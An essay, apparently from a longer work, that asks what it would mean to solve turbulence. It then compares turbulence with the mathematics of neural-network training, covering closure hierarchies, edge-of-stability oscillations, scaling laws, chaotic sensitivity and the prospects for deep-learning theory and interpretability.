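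Marin notes in *The mathematical dawn of fluid dynamics* that growing computing power led some scientists to call turbulence "a solved problem", and asks whether simulating something also settles the mathematical questions about it. Simulating flow in the pipe does not settle them, because each run gives the pressure for only one Reynolds number and one shape.

### Deriving it

McComb considers the fundamental problem to be closure for isotropic turbulence, which has no walls and no preferred direction. He contrasts turbulent flow in a pipe with laminar flow, where the equations give the exact velocity once the viscosity is known. Viscosity sums up the effect of molecular collisions, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to sum up the effect of eddies. McComb would accept an approximate solution if it were accurate enough.

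Theoretical physicists and mathematicians can also mean different things by a solution. In *Geometric Solution of Turbulent Mixing* (2025), Migdal says the relevant solution for a chaotic system is its invariant measure, a probability distribution over all possible states that does not change over time. Every average of the flow would follow from it. The Clay Institute's problem is instead whether individual flows stay smooth, so solving it does not provide any of these averages.

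The derivation standard may seem unfairly strict. Physics Today's *Lessons from hydrodynamic turbulence* points out that quantum mechanics would also count as unsolved if it had to provide a complete first-principles account of complex atoms and molecules. McComb similarly writes in *Is turbulence research still in its infancy?* (2021) that systems with many strongly interacting parts are just as intractable in nuclear and particle physics.

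But the comparison with atoms is only partly fair. A physicist can add terms to an approximate calculation of a helium atom's energy and watch the result converge, so the size of the remaining error is known. Closures for turbulence cannot be improved term by term in this way. TU Darmstadt's *Making turbulence predictable* describes how Martin Oberlack's group is trying to do better by transforming the problem so that only a finite number of equations remain. Solving them still takes a supercomputer, and the group plans a very large simulation to study the distribution of velocities at single points.

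By this standard Feynman's question is still open, because the von Kármán constant in the friction law comes from measurement.

### Knowing why

In his 1992 article *In What Sense Is Turbulence an Unsolved Problem?*, Nelkin answered that there was no clear physical understanding of the observed phenomena. In 1999 he wrote that the basic situation had not changed. Feynman had hoped for something similar in the second volume of his lectures. He wanted people to one day have a method for seeing the "qualitative content" of equations, so that they could look at the equations for water and recognise the patterns that appear between rotating cylinders.

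A recent theory of pipe friction shows what such an understanding could look like. The eddies next to the wall exchange slow fluid for fast fluid, and this exchange causes the drag. If these eddies have size *s* and velocity $v_s$, the stress on the wall is about $\rho U v_s$, where *U* is the mean speed in the pipe. Kolmogorov's 1941 theory gives $v_s\approx U(s/R)^{1/3}$ in a pipe of radius *R*, so the friction relative to $\rho U^2$ is

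$$f\approx\left(\frac sR\right)^{1/3}.$$

On a rough wall, *s* is the size of the bumps, so *f* does not depend on the Reynolds number. On a smooth wall, *s* is the size of the smallest eddies, about $R\,\mathrm{Re}^{-3/4}$, so *f* falls as $\mathrm{Re}^{-1/4}$. Engineers had found both rules by experiment. In *Is turbulence a critical phenomenon?*, Goldenfeld tried to repeat the steps that led to the theory of the critical point. He combined the two rules into a single scaling law for all pipes and confirmed it with Nikuradse's 1933 data.

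This picture explains two exponents that other theories of pipe friction take from measurement, but it is only approximately right. Between Reynolds numbers of one million and ten million, the friction in a smooth pipe falls by about 30 per cent, while the formula predicts 44 per cent. The logarithmic law fits better in this range but gives less insight into what the eddies do.

Gamburd makes the same distinction about OpenAI's blow-up proof. He thinks a computer check establishes that the theorem is true, but Lamb was hoping to see why it is true. Lei and Ren's readable version of the proof partly addresses this complaint.

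### Does calling turbulence emergent help?

Philosophers call a system's behaviour "emergent" when it is hard or impossible to infer from the rules for the system's parts. Three accounts of emergence are relevant to turbulence, and they differ on what makes the inference hard or impossible.

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that scientists can reduce everything to simple laws without being able to reconstruct the world from them, and that each level of size and complexity has its own regularities that need separate research. This argument applies well to turbulence. Frisch and Orszag likewise wrote in 1990 that classical physics poses problems as demanding as any at the frontier of physics, even though its basic equations have often been known for centuries.

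Anderson's main example, in which a large system can settle into a state with less symmetry than its laws, fits turbulence less well. In a crystal, for instance, atoms occupy particular positions, although the laws favour no position over another. Small eddies do nearly the opposite. A pipe or a grid gives the flow a direction, but the cascade largely removes it, so the statistics of the small eddies regain symmetries of the equations. Physicists can also get from molecules to a fluid, and that step gives them the viscosity. The difficulty comes afterwards, in getting from the velocity field to its averages, which is not a similar change of level.

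The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a narrower definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A feature of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. This describes an individual turbulent flow reasonably well. The best way anyone knows to find out where the eddies behind an object will be in a twentieth of a second is to compute every step in between.

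Weak emergence describes the statistics less well. The four-fifths law follows from the equations in a few lines, given the right conditions on the flow. The scaling exponents of the velocity currently require simulation or measurement, but Bedau's definition requires that there be no shorter route, and nobody has shown this. The exponents for a dye in Kraichnan's model would have looked weakly emergent in 1990, but three groups derived them in 1995. Theorems on fluids that act as computers rule out general shortcuts, but only for predicting the paths of particles in specially designed steady flows. The velocity exponents may seem weakly emergent only because nobody has derived them yet.

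In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman, also a philosopher, distinguishes asking why a pattern occurred on one occasion from asking why it occurs in many systems that differ in their details. Answering the second question requires showing that the details don't matter. A full simulation can't show this, because it includes all of them. The renormalization group can, at least for the critical point, by repeatedly blurring the system so that most of the details drop out. The few features that remain determine the exponents, which is why some fluids and magnets share them.

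The onset of turbulence in a pipe matches Batterman's account closely. The exponent 0.276 comes from directed percolation, a model of contagion that contains no fluid, and Lemoult and colleagues took measurements to check whether real puffs meet the model's conditions. But the critical Reynolds number of 2,040 depends on the details of the flow and had to be measured separately. Similarly, the renormalization group gives the exponents at a liquid's critical point but not the temperature at which a particular liquid reaches it. So an explanation of Batterman's kind can be complete and still leave numbers that someone has to compute or measure.

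Kolmogorov's theory has the form Batterman asks for, since it explains why flows driven in different ways share a spectrum. But nobody has derived its main assumption, that small eddies don't depend on the details of how the flow is driven. Batterman's account is the most useful of the three here because it identifies what is still missing from a theory of the small eddies.

### How long have the answers taken?

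Procaccia and Sreenivasan argue that turbulence poses many related problems rather than a single one, although part of the field regarded the scaling exponents as the important problem. The table gives dates for eight such problems, as of December 2026.

| Problem | Posed | Answered | Delay in years | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spectrum of small eddies | 1938 | 1941 | 3 | Dimensional argument from unproved assumptions, confirmed by measurement |
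| Exponents for a dye in Kraichnan's model | 1968 | 1995 | 27 | Derivation, for an artificial flow |
| Onsager's conjecture | 1949 | 2018 | 69 | Proof |
| Regularity of Navier-Stokes solutions | 1934 | 2026 | 92 | Proof, by counterexample |
| Critical Reynolds number of a pipe | 1883 | 2011 | 128 | Measurement |
| Intermittency exponents of the velocity | 1962 | Open | 64 so far | Measured but not derived |
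| Zeroth law of dissipation | 1935 | Open | 91 so far | Measured in some flows but not proved |
| Closure of the averaged equations | 1895 | Open | 131 so far | Working models with fitted constants |

Almost every date here depends on what counts as an answer. The critical Reynolds number has the longest delay of the answered problems, yet Reynolds had already put it at about 2,000, within 2 per cent of the modern value. For engineers the delay was therefore close to zero, but no one has derived the value in the 143 years since.

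Onsager's conjecture has several possible dates as well. Isett's proof appeared in a journal in 2018 but had been public since 2016. Eyink and others had proved half of the conjecture in 1994, and the case of an exponent of exactly 1/3 remains open. The starting date is also debatable, because mathematicians had apparently not heard of the conjecture before 1990, so hardly anyone was trying to prove it for more than half of the 69 years. Similarly, Kraichnan introduced his model in 1968, but theorists took up its exponents in earnest only after he argued in 1994 that they were anomalous. The derivations appeared a year later.

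Whether OpenAI's proof of 8 September 2026 settled the regularity problem depends on how the problem is worded. The proof used an external force, which the official statement allows. Two weeks later, the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that it settled the Clay Institute's question but not the more important one, about a fluid with no external force. By then three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's construction cannot work without a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced an unforced blow-up on 20 November, using a different method. Both results came 26 years after the prize was announced in 2000.

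Deriving the exponents might not even be a well-posed problem. A commentary from the American Physical Society (2023) points out that power laws are expected at the smallest scales, where viscosity makes the flow smooth, but that the case for them is weaker in the inertial range. If the structure functions there only resemble power laws, the sixth-order exponent has no exact value to derive.

The average delay depends as much on which problems are chosen as on which dates are used. The five answered problems took 64 years on average. A list of famous hard problems might easily omit the spectrum and the dye, and without them the average is 96 years. Neither average includes the three open problems, whose delays are still growing.

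## How is neural network training like turbulence?

The rule for training a neural network is fully known and fits on one line. Computers routinely apply it, as they do the Navier-Stokes equations, but nobody can derive from it how well a large network will perform. The resemblance goes deeper if the difficulties of turbulence also appear in training.

### The rule that trains a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer gives the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The largest networks have hundreds of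 billions of parameters.

Training fits these parameters to examples. A quantity called the loss, *L*, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, and the gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss rises with each of them. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

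The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each, *a* and *b*, and its output for an input of 1 is *ab*. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, each training step subtracts $\eta(ab-1)b$ from *a* and $\eta(ab-1)a$ from *b*, where η is the learning rate. This rule is nonlinear even for such a small network, because the weights multiply each other. Starting from *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.1 with η = 0.1, one step changes the weights to 2.008 and 0.26, which moves the output from 0.20 to 0.52.

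### Equations of motion in plain sight

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that the "equations of motion" of training are directly visible. In many sciences, researchers have to infer the governing equations from observations. In deep learning, they can write down the network, the loss and the update rule, inspect every training example, and record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, because the parts interact nonlinearly in a space with an enormous number of dimensions and the data have no simple description.

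Simon and colleagues model a future theory of neural network training on physics in general. They compare simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly with the hydrogen atom, and very wide networks with a gas of so many molecules that only its bulk properties matter. They also compare patterns found by experiment with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Fluids are only a small part of the comparison, mainly through the Reynolds number. Engineers who can't solve the equations for a turbulent flow can still use that number to judge whether a flow will be turbulent, and Simon and colleagues hope for similar guidance about training.

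Other comparisons with fluids seem to be rare. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) draws on about 200 papers to connect language models with the theory of vibrations and chaos, but its physical analogies are mostly springs, pendulums and balls in valleys. Most of the relevant results on training and on turbulence therefore come from researchers who were not comparing the two.

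### Is there a Reynolds number for training?

Engineers can test scale models because flows with the same shape and Reynolds number are equivalent. Training has similar rules. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the parameters on nearly the same path. For example, 10,000 steps with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1 resemble 5,000 steps with batches of 512 and a learning rate of 0.2. For optimisers that adapt the step size to each parameter, theory suggests that the learning rate should instead grow as the square root of the batch size.

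Neural network training also has a counterpart to the scale model. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, but a set of scaling rules called the Maximal Update Parameterization keeps it nearly constant. Engineers can then find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory behind the rules concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at practical widths.

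The analogy is useful but imprecise. Similarity between flows follows exactly from the Navier-Stokes equations, but these rules are approximate. Training also has many such numbers, and no single one characterises its behaviour the way the Reynolds number does for flow in a pipe.

### A chain of equations that width can cut

The closure problem of turbulence is that its chain of equations never ends. A similar chain appears when one tries to track a network's outputs during training without tracking its parameters.

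Let $f(x)$ be the output for input *x*, and let the loss be half the average squared error over *n* examples with right answers $y_\beta$. If the steps are very small, the output changes as

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{\beta}K(x,x_\beta)\,\big(f(x_\beta)-y_\beta\big), \qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

*K*, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly learning from one example changes the output for another. If *K* were constant, this equation would be linear and easy to solve. But *K* depends on the parameters, so it needs its own equation.

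For the two-weight network, $K=a^2+b^2$ and $dK/dt=-4f(f-1)$. The right side contains only *f*, so the chain ends after two equations. In a realistic network it goes on. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau derived the full chain, the neural tangent hierarchy, in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019). Each kernel's rate of change depends on a kernel that involves one more example:

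$$\frac{dK_r}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\frac1n\sum_\beta K_{r+1}(\ldots,x_\beta)\,\big(f(x_\beta)-y_\beta\big),$$

where $K_2$ is the neural tangent kernel and *m* is the width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Turbulence has no equivalent of the factor $1/\sqrt m$. In a network of width $m = 10{,}000$ the factor is 1/100, so each further equation in the chain has less effect on the outputs, and the error from cutting the chain shrinks as the network gets wider. Cutting the chain this way meets Narasimha's standard for a "rational" closure, as the theory of gases does.

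The simplest cut keeps *K* fixed, but this leaves out much of what makes networks useful. In this regime, which theorists call lazy, each weight barely moves, although the small changes add up to a large change in the output. The hidden layers therefore never learn to pick out new features of the data. Recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model on a new task comes close to this regime, but Simon and colleagues report that theories of it often overestimate how much data ordinary networks need.

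To get a wide network that learns features, theorists divide its output by the width instead of by the square root of the width. The weights then have to move further, and *K* changes substantially, so theorists can no longer cut the chain at the first kernel. Width still helps, because they can describe the whole population of neurons with a probability distribution instead of tracking each one, though the resulting equations can be hard to solve. Many theorists regard practical networks as rough approximations to infinitely large ones, but nobody has proved this.

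The two chains also arise differently. The chain in turbulence comes from averaging, while the one in training appears even for a single run, because the outputs alone don't determine the parameters. Training therefore has a closure problem in form, but its difficulty is closer to that of a gas than to that of turbulence.

### Averaging over oscillations

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, which can make the process unstable. On a parabola $\tfrac12Sx^2$ with curvature *S*, each step multiplies *x* by $1-\eta S$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If *S* is greater than $2/\eta$, *x* changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows without limit. For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction. According to textbook theory, training should therefore work only while the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

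In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the examples at once, the sharpness usually rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered around that value for most of the remaining training. They called this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows an image-recognition network trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which makes the threshold $2/\eta$ equal to 200. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The parameters began to swing back and forth across a narrow valley in the loss, and the loss rose. The sharpness then fell below 200, and the swings died down.

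The oscillations lower the sharpness $S$. If the parameters are displaced by $x$ along the sharpest direction, the gradient there contains an extra term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$. Because $x$ is squared, this term points the same way on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness.

The two-weight network shows the effect. When it fits perfectly, its sharpness is $a^2+b^2$. Infinitely small steps would leave $a^2-b^2$ unchanged, but a step of size η multiplies it by $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$. With η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 20. If training starts at *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.22, where the sharpness is about 25, the error grows from 0.1 to about 4 in eleven steps. The swings in the error reduce $a^2-b^2$, and the weights settle at a sharpness of about 13. In a larger network, the sharpness usually climbs again, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

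When several directions are at the edge, the individual swings are, in the words of Cohen and colleagues, "complex and often chaotic". They therefore did what Reynolds did and averaged. They split the parameters into a smooth path *w* and an oscillation δ that averages to zero, expanded the gradient around the smooth path, and took the average over time. The result is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\nabla_w\langle H(w),\Sigma\rangle\right], \qquad \Sigma=\overline{\delta\,\delta^{T}},$$

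where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and the angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products.

The unknown Σ closely resembles the Reynolds stress. Both contain averages of products of fluctuations, and both represent the lasting effect of those fluctuations on the mean. But Cohen and colleagues could find Σ without fitting a constant. They required that no curvature rise above $2/\eta$, that the oscillations occur only in directions where the curvature equals $2/\eta$, and that Σ be a possible set of averages. Only one Σ meets all three conditions. With a single unstable direction, the oscillations have a mean square size of

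$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2},$$

which is just enough to cancel the rise in sharpness that the loss gradient would otherwise cause. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting equation a central flow.

In tests on six kinds of network, some trained on small photographs and others on a sorting task, the central flow generally stayed close to the real training path, while an equation without the oscillation term drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction, even though they looked erratic. It was less accurate at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinear functions, such as the one that replaces negative values with zero.

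The original derivation was informal. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, introduces a small parameter ε by assuming the loss has the form $g+\varepsilon h$, where *g* describes a steep valley with a flat floor and $\varepsilon h$ is a gentle slope along it. As ε shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. The parameters swing across the valley from one step to the next, the sharpness rises and falls over about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ steps, and progress along the valley takes about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ steps. With ε = 0.0001, these times are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow describes the slowest motion. Berthier calls the result a well-supported conjecture rather than a theorem, and has to assume that the limiting path stays in the stable region.

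Reynolds averaging has no such separation to rely on, and the separation in training is imperfect. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillations, much as the k-epsilon model does for the energy of turbulent fluctuations. *Edge Flow* reproduces the overshoot in sharpness that the central flow misses. Farid also found several curvatures 5 to 14 per cent above $2/\eta$ in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whereas the central flow holds them at exactly $2/\eta$.

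This likeness is the closest in mathematical form, but theorists have got further with training than with turbulence. However, engineers use turbulence models to save computation, while computing a central flow takes more computation than training the network. The theory also covers only training on all the examples at once. With random batches, it isn't clear that the parameters oscillate around any smooth path.

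### Power laws of size and data

Kolmogorov's K41 theory predicts that the energy of small eddies follows a power law. Deep learning has power laws too. Within a family of networks, the loss on new examples falls as

$$L\propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, as long as there is enough data and computing power. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the amount of computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data in language models. At those values, a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 16 per cent, and a tenfold increase in data lowers it by 20 per cent.

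Kolmogorov derived the exponent 5/3 by dimensional analysis from an assumption about small eddies. Dimensional analysis can't determine the exponent α because the number of parameters or examples has no units, so researchers fit α to measurements. Simon and colleagues note that the fitted exponents don't look like simple fractions and that no theory can reliably predict them for realistic networks.

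One candidate explanation traces the power laws to the data. Suppose that a task consists of many separate patterns, and that the *k*-th most important contributes $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss until the network learns it. A network with room for the first *N* patterns is left with

$$\sum_{k>N}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The exponent then comes from the data, so a different task should have a different exponent. An early survey by Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017 agrees with this, finding exponents for data that varied by task from about 0.07 to 0.35. Other proposed explanations involve the number of dimensions in the data or the way networks pack many features into few neurons. The network's design and the training method may also matter.

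Theorists can derive the exponents for lazy networks, given the kernel and the structure of the data. Similarly, they can derive the exponents in Kraichnan's model of a dye in a random flow because its equation is linear. In both subjects, people most want to understand the nonlinear case.

The resemblance to K41 is therefore weak. Neural scaling laws are more like the high-order exponents of turbulence, which researchers have measured but not derived. But the turbulence exponents appear to be much the same in different flows, whereas the neural exponents change with the data.

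A better counterpart to universality may be the similarity between different trained networks. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. They also report that the internal representations of vision and language networks become more alike as the networks improve, although how alike they appear depends on the measure used. These networks may be alike because they learn from data with the same structure, whereas small eddies are alike because the cascade erases the details of what drives them.

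### Does a tiny change alter the outcome?

Like turbulence, training can magnify tiny differences at some learning rates. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a small image classifier at many learning rates. Over one range, at the edge of stability, the final sharpness varied smoothly with the learning rate. At higher learning rates, slight changes in the rate produced very different results. A map of the outcomes for different starting parameters showed fractal patterns.

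Fast learning seems to come with some sensitivity to small differences. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found that training was most efficient near the learning rate at which the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of small differences, first became positive. One of the networks had only 83 parameters. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, networks reached 90 per cent accuracy soonest when small differences grew from nearly all the starting points.

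Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue for a stronger kind of unpredictability. They began with a network of four weights and eight training examples, in which the two hidden neurons can end up identical or as mirror images of each other. The starting points that lead to one outcome are riddled with points that lead to another. The chance that two starting points a distance ε apart give different outcomes is

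$$f(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{0.08}.$$

Halving this chance would require starting values nearly 6,000 times more precise.

They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, networks learned to read handwritten digits with half of the labels deliberately corrupted, and they classified the outcomes by which neurons had effectively switched off. The chance of a different outcome hardly changed as the distance between starting points varied over ten orders of magnitude. Changing a single parameter by the smallest amount that the computer could represent altered the outcome 48 per cent of the time. Some of these tests had no randomness in the computation. The pattern also appeared with correct labels and in other types of network, including a language model. Smaller learning rates made the results reproducible but usually made performance somewhat worse.

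This resembles Lorenz's limit on forecasts, but the causes differ. In turbulence, errors spread from small eddies to large ones. According to Ly and Gong, training is drawn towards symmetric configurations, such as those with two identical neurons, but can escape along unstable directions. They established this mechanism in the four-weight network but found only signs of it in the larger networks.

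The outcomes also differ only slightly. Two of the digit-reading networks with almost identical starting points gave different answers for about 2.9 per cent of inputs. As in repeated wind-tunnel runs, the details differ but the overall result is much the same. Training closely resembles turbulence in this respect, as long as the learning rate is high enough.

### Rough landscapes

Turbulence is also multifractal, with roughness that varies from place to place. Some researchers have looked for the same property in the loss landscape, a surface whose height is the loss at each setting of the parameters. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reported that this landscape looks fractal early in training, and that the parameters later move to smoother regions.

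*Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* (Ly and Gong, 2025) develops this into a model and mentions turbulence as another multifractal system. The model describes the roughness at each point by an exponent *H*. Over a short distance *d*, the loss changes by about $d^H$, just as the velocity in a turbulent flow changes by about $r^h$ over a distance *r*. Ly and Gong's artificial landscape, with *H* between 0.3 and 0.7, reproduces several features of real training, including the edge of stability and clusters of nearly equal low points. They also measured the landscape around an image-recognition network and found a continuous range of exponents, which extended towards smoother values as training went on.

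The link is weaker than the shared mathematics suggests. The exponents of turbulence describe the motion of the fluid, but those of the landscape describe the loss surface rather than the motion of the parameters across it. The landscape measurements also come from two-dimensional slices through a space with millions of dimensions. At short enough distances, the loss of such a network is smooth almost everywhere, so the power laws can hold only over a limited range. Turbulence has a lower limit too, but Kolmogorov's theory predicts it from the viscosity and the dissipation rate, and the landscape model has no comparable prediction.

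## What does turbulence suggest about a theory of deep learning?

Turbulence and neural network training share a good deal of mathematics, but some of their differences make a theory of deep learning easier to find than a theory of turbulence, and others make it harder.

### What makes networks easier to study than fluids

Someone training a network can record every weight at every step, whereas an experimenter with a hot wire records one component of a flow's velocity at one point. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary on the paper by Simon and colleagues, counts this access as a reason for optimism. Its other reason is that physicists usually find special cases before the underlying law, but in deep learning the lowest-level law is already known.

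The history of turbulence weakens both points. Physicists have had the lowest-level law of fluids since 1845 and have been able to record every velocity in a simulated turbulent flow since 1972, but they still haven't derived the scaling exponents.

It probably matters more that researchers can change a network at will. They can rerun its training from the same starting weights, alter only the learning rate or a single training example, and see what difference that makes. A small network trains in minutes, whereas a single direct measurement of the laws that turbulent puffs follow in a pipe would take about 100 years.

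Researchers can also replace a network with one that is easier to understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Kraichnan made progress on turbulence by inventing a simpler random flow, but his results didn't automatically apply to water. But if someone invents a simpler network that works equally well, engineers can use it instead.

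There may be a limit to such simplification. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) traces the difficulty of understanding training to sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback, in which each step depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. All three are part of how networks learn, so removing them would change the learning. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. This seems right for the exact path of the weights, but it needn't apply to averages. Individual turbulent flows are just as unpredictable, yet their averages obey the four-fifths law.

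### What makes them harder

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier-Stokes equations need only two numbers from the fluid itself, its density and its viscosity. The outcome of training depends on the data, and no short equation describes a large collection of photographs or text. Simon and colleagues point to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no single method can learn successfully from completely arbitrary data. Networks must therefore rely on something that real data have in common. There are some candidates, such as the power law that word frequencies follow in many languages, but *Thoughts on learning mechanics* knows of no satisfying theory of data. The closest it finds is the single-index model, in which the right answer *y* depends on the input **x** only through one direction **w**:

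$$y=g(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x).$$

If **x** lists the brightness of a million pixels, the answer is a nonlinear function *g* of a single weighted sum of those values. This captures the idea that only a few features of the input matter, but recognising a dog takes far more than one weighted sum.

A theory can still make some predictions by measuring properties of the data without explaining them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast a language model's loss falls as its training text grows, using two measured properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is given.

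A rough argument shows why these two might be enough. Suppose the correlation between tokens *n* places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A text of *P* tokens allows one to measure correlations with an error of about $P^{-1/2}$, so a network can detect them only up to a distance $n^*$, where

$$(n^*)^{-\beta}\approx P^{-1/2},\qquad n^*\approx P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

If uncertainty about the next token approaches its lowest possible value as $n^{-\gamma}$, the avoidable part of the loss is then about

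$$(n^*)^{-\gamma}\approx P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, ten times as much text would lower the avoidable loss by 21 per cent.

The formula that Cagnetta and colleagues derive has no adjustable constants, yet it closely matched the measured scaling of two types of language model on two collections of text, one of them simple children's stories. No one has done as much for the velocity exponents of turbulence. But the formula covers only scaling with the amount of data, and it requires measuring the two properties again for each new kind of text.

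Network designs also keep changing, whereas water in a pipe still becomes turbulent at the same Reynolds number as in 1883. A theory could still apply as designs change if different designs behave alike. Simon and colleagues report that two very different designs for recognising images perform about equally well when given the same data and computing power. But they list the extent of such similarity as an open question, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

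The biggest difference between turbulence and deep learning is what people want to know. An aircraft designer needs the average drag and has no interest in a particular eddy, but people often want to know about a particular neural network, for instance whether it will lie to its users. *Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, points out that their proposed theory offers no hope of working out which algorithms a particular network has learned, or of auditing it.

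Turbulence research provides no precedent for that task. But a network is easier to examine than an eddy in one respect, because its weights stay fixed after training unless someone changes them. Researchers can study it for as long as they like, even if they could not have predicted the result of training.

### Will there be a theory?

Simon and colleagues say there will be a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. They want to start from the update rule, predict average quantities that experiments can check, and state where the theory stops applying.

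One of their examples is neural collapse. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues found that when a network finishes learning to sort inputs into classes, its last hidden layer represents each class as a tight cluster. The clusters' centres are all equally far apart, so with three classes they form an equilateral triangle. By the next year, theorists had explained this as the arrangement that minimises a standard loss when training also slightly penalises large weights.

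They also reply to several doubts:

- To the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, they answer that other sciences took decades too, and that large networks have only recently given theorists so much to measure.
- Large language models may be too complex to explain from first principles for now, but "local theories" of small parts can already be useful, for example in choosing learning rates.
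- Some people think the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think that both are necessary.
- If AI might eventually understand itself before people do, they reply that human oversight will still require a theory that people can follow.

*Quick paper review* accepts that there will probably be some theory of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Most of the work so far explains results that experimenters already had. The main practical success is a set of rules for adjusting learning rates as networks grow, and the review says engineers could have found these by trial and error or from toy models.

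Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical, although they are criticising mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network through its neurons and the connections between them. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that complex systems rarely reduce to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using these to make models more honest.

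The weather comparison supports them less than it seems to. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they are vastly smaller than anything in a forecast. There is no such gap in size between large and small eddies, which is why turbulence has a closure problem. Nobody knows whether there is a comparable gap between a network's neurons and its behaviour, so a high-level description of a network might also have a closure problem.

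They also note that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they suggest, the model could probably have been far smaller.

Turbulence shows that some properties of a very complex system can have a short description. One snapshot from the largest simulation takes up half a petabyte, yet Kolmogorov's spectrum fits on one line, because it describes only how energy is distributed across eddies of different sizes. But Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any short explanation loses the unusual cases, where the risks often lie, and turbulence supports this. Kolmogorov's theory is nearly right about typical velocity differences between points in the flow but badly wrong about the rarest and most violent ones.

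They also cite the poor record of attempts to explain how networks work. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision, but its output hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In another project, researchers spent months finding the neurons behind a single task in a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a slight change in the task's format made their explanation less accurate.

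Google DeepMind's interpretability team has settled for partial understanding. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) says the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. The team had expected detectors built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still sees useful results in the field, but says they all came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, describes its new policy of judging methods by concrete safety tasks on current models.

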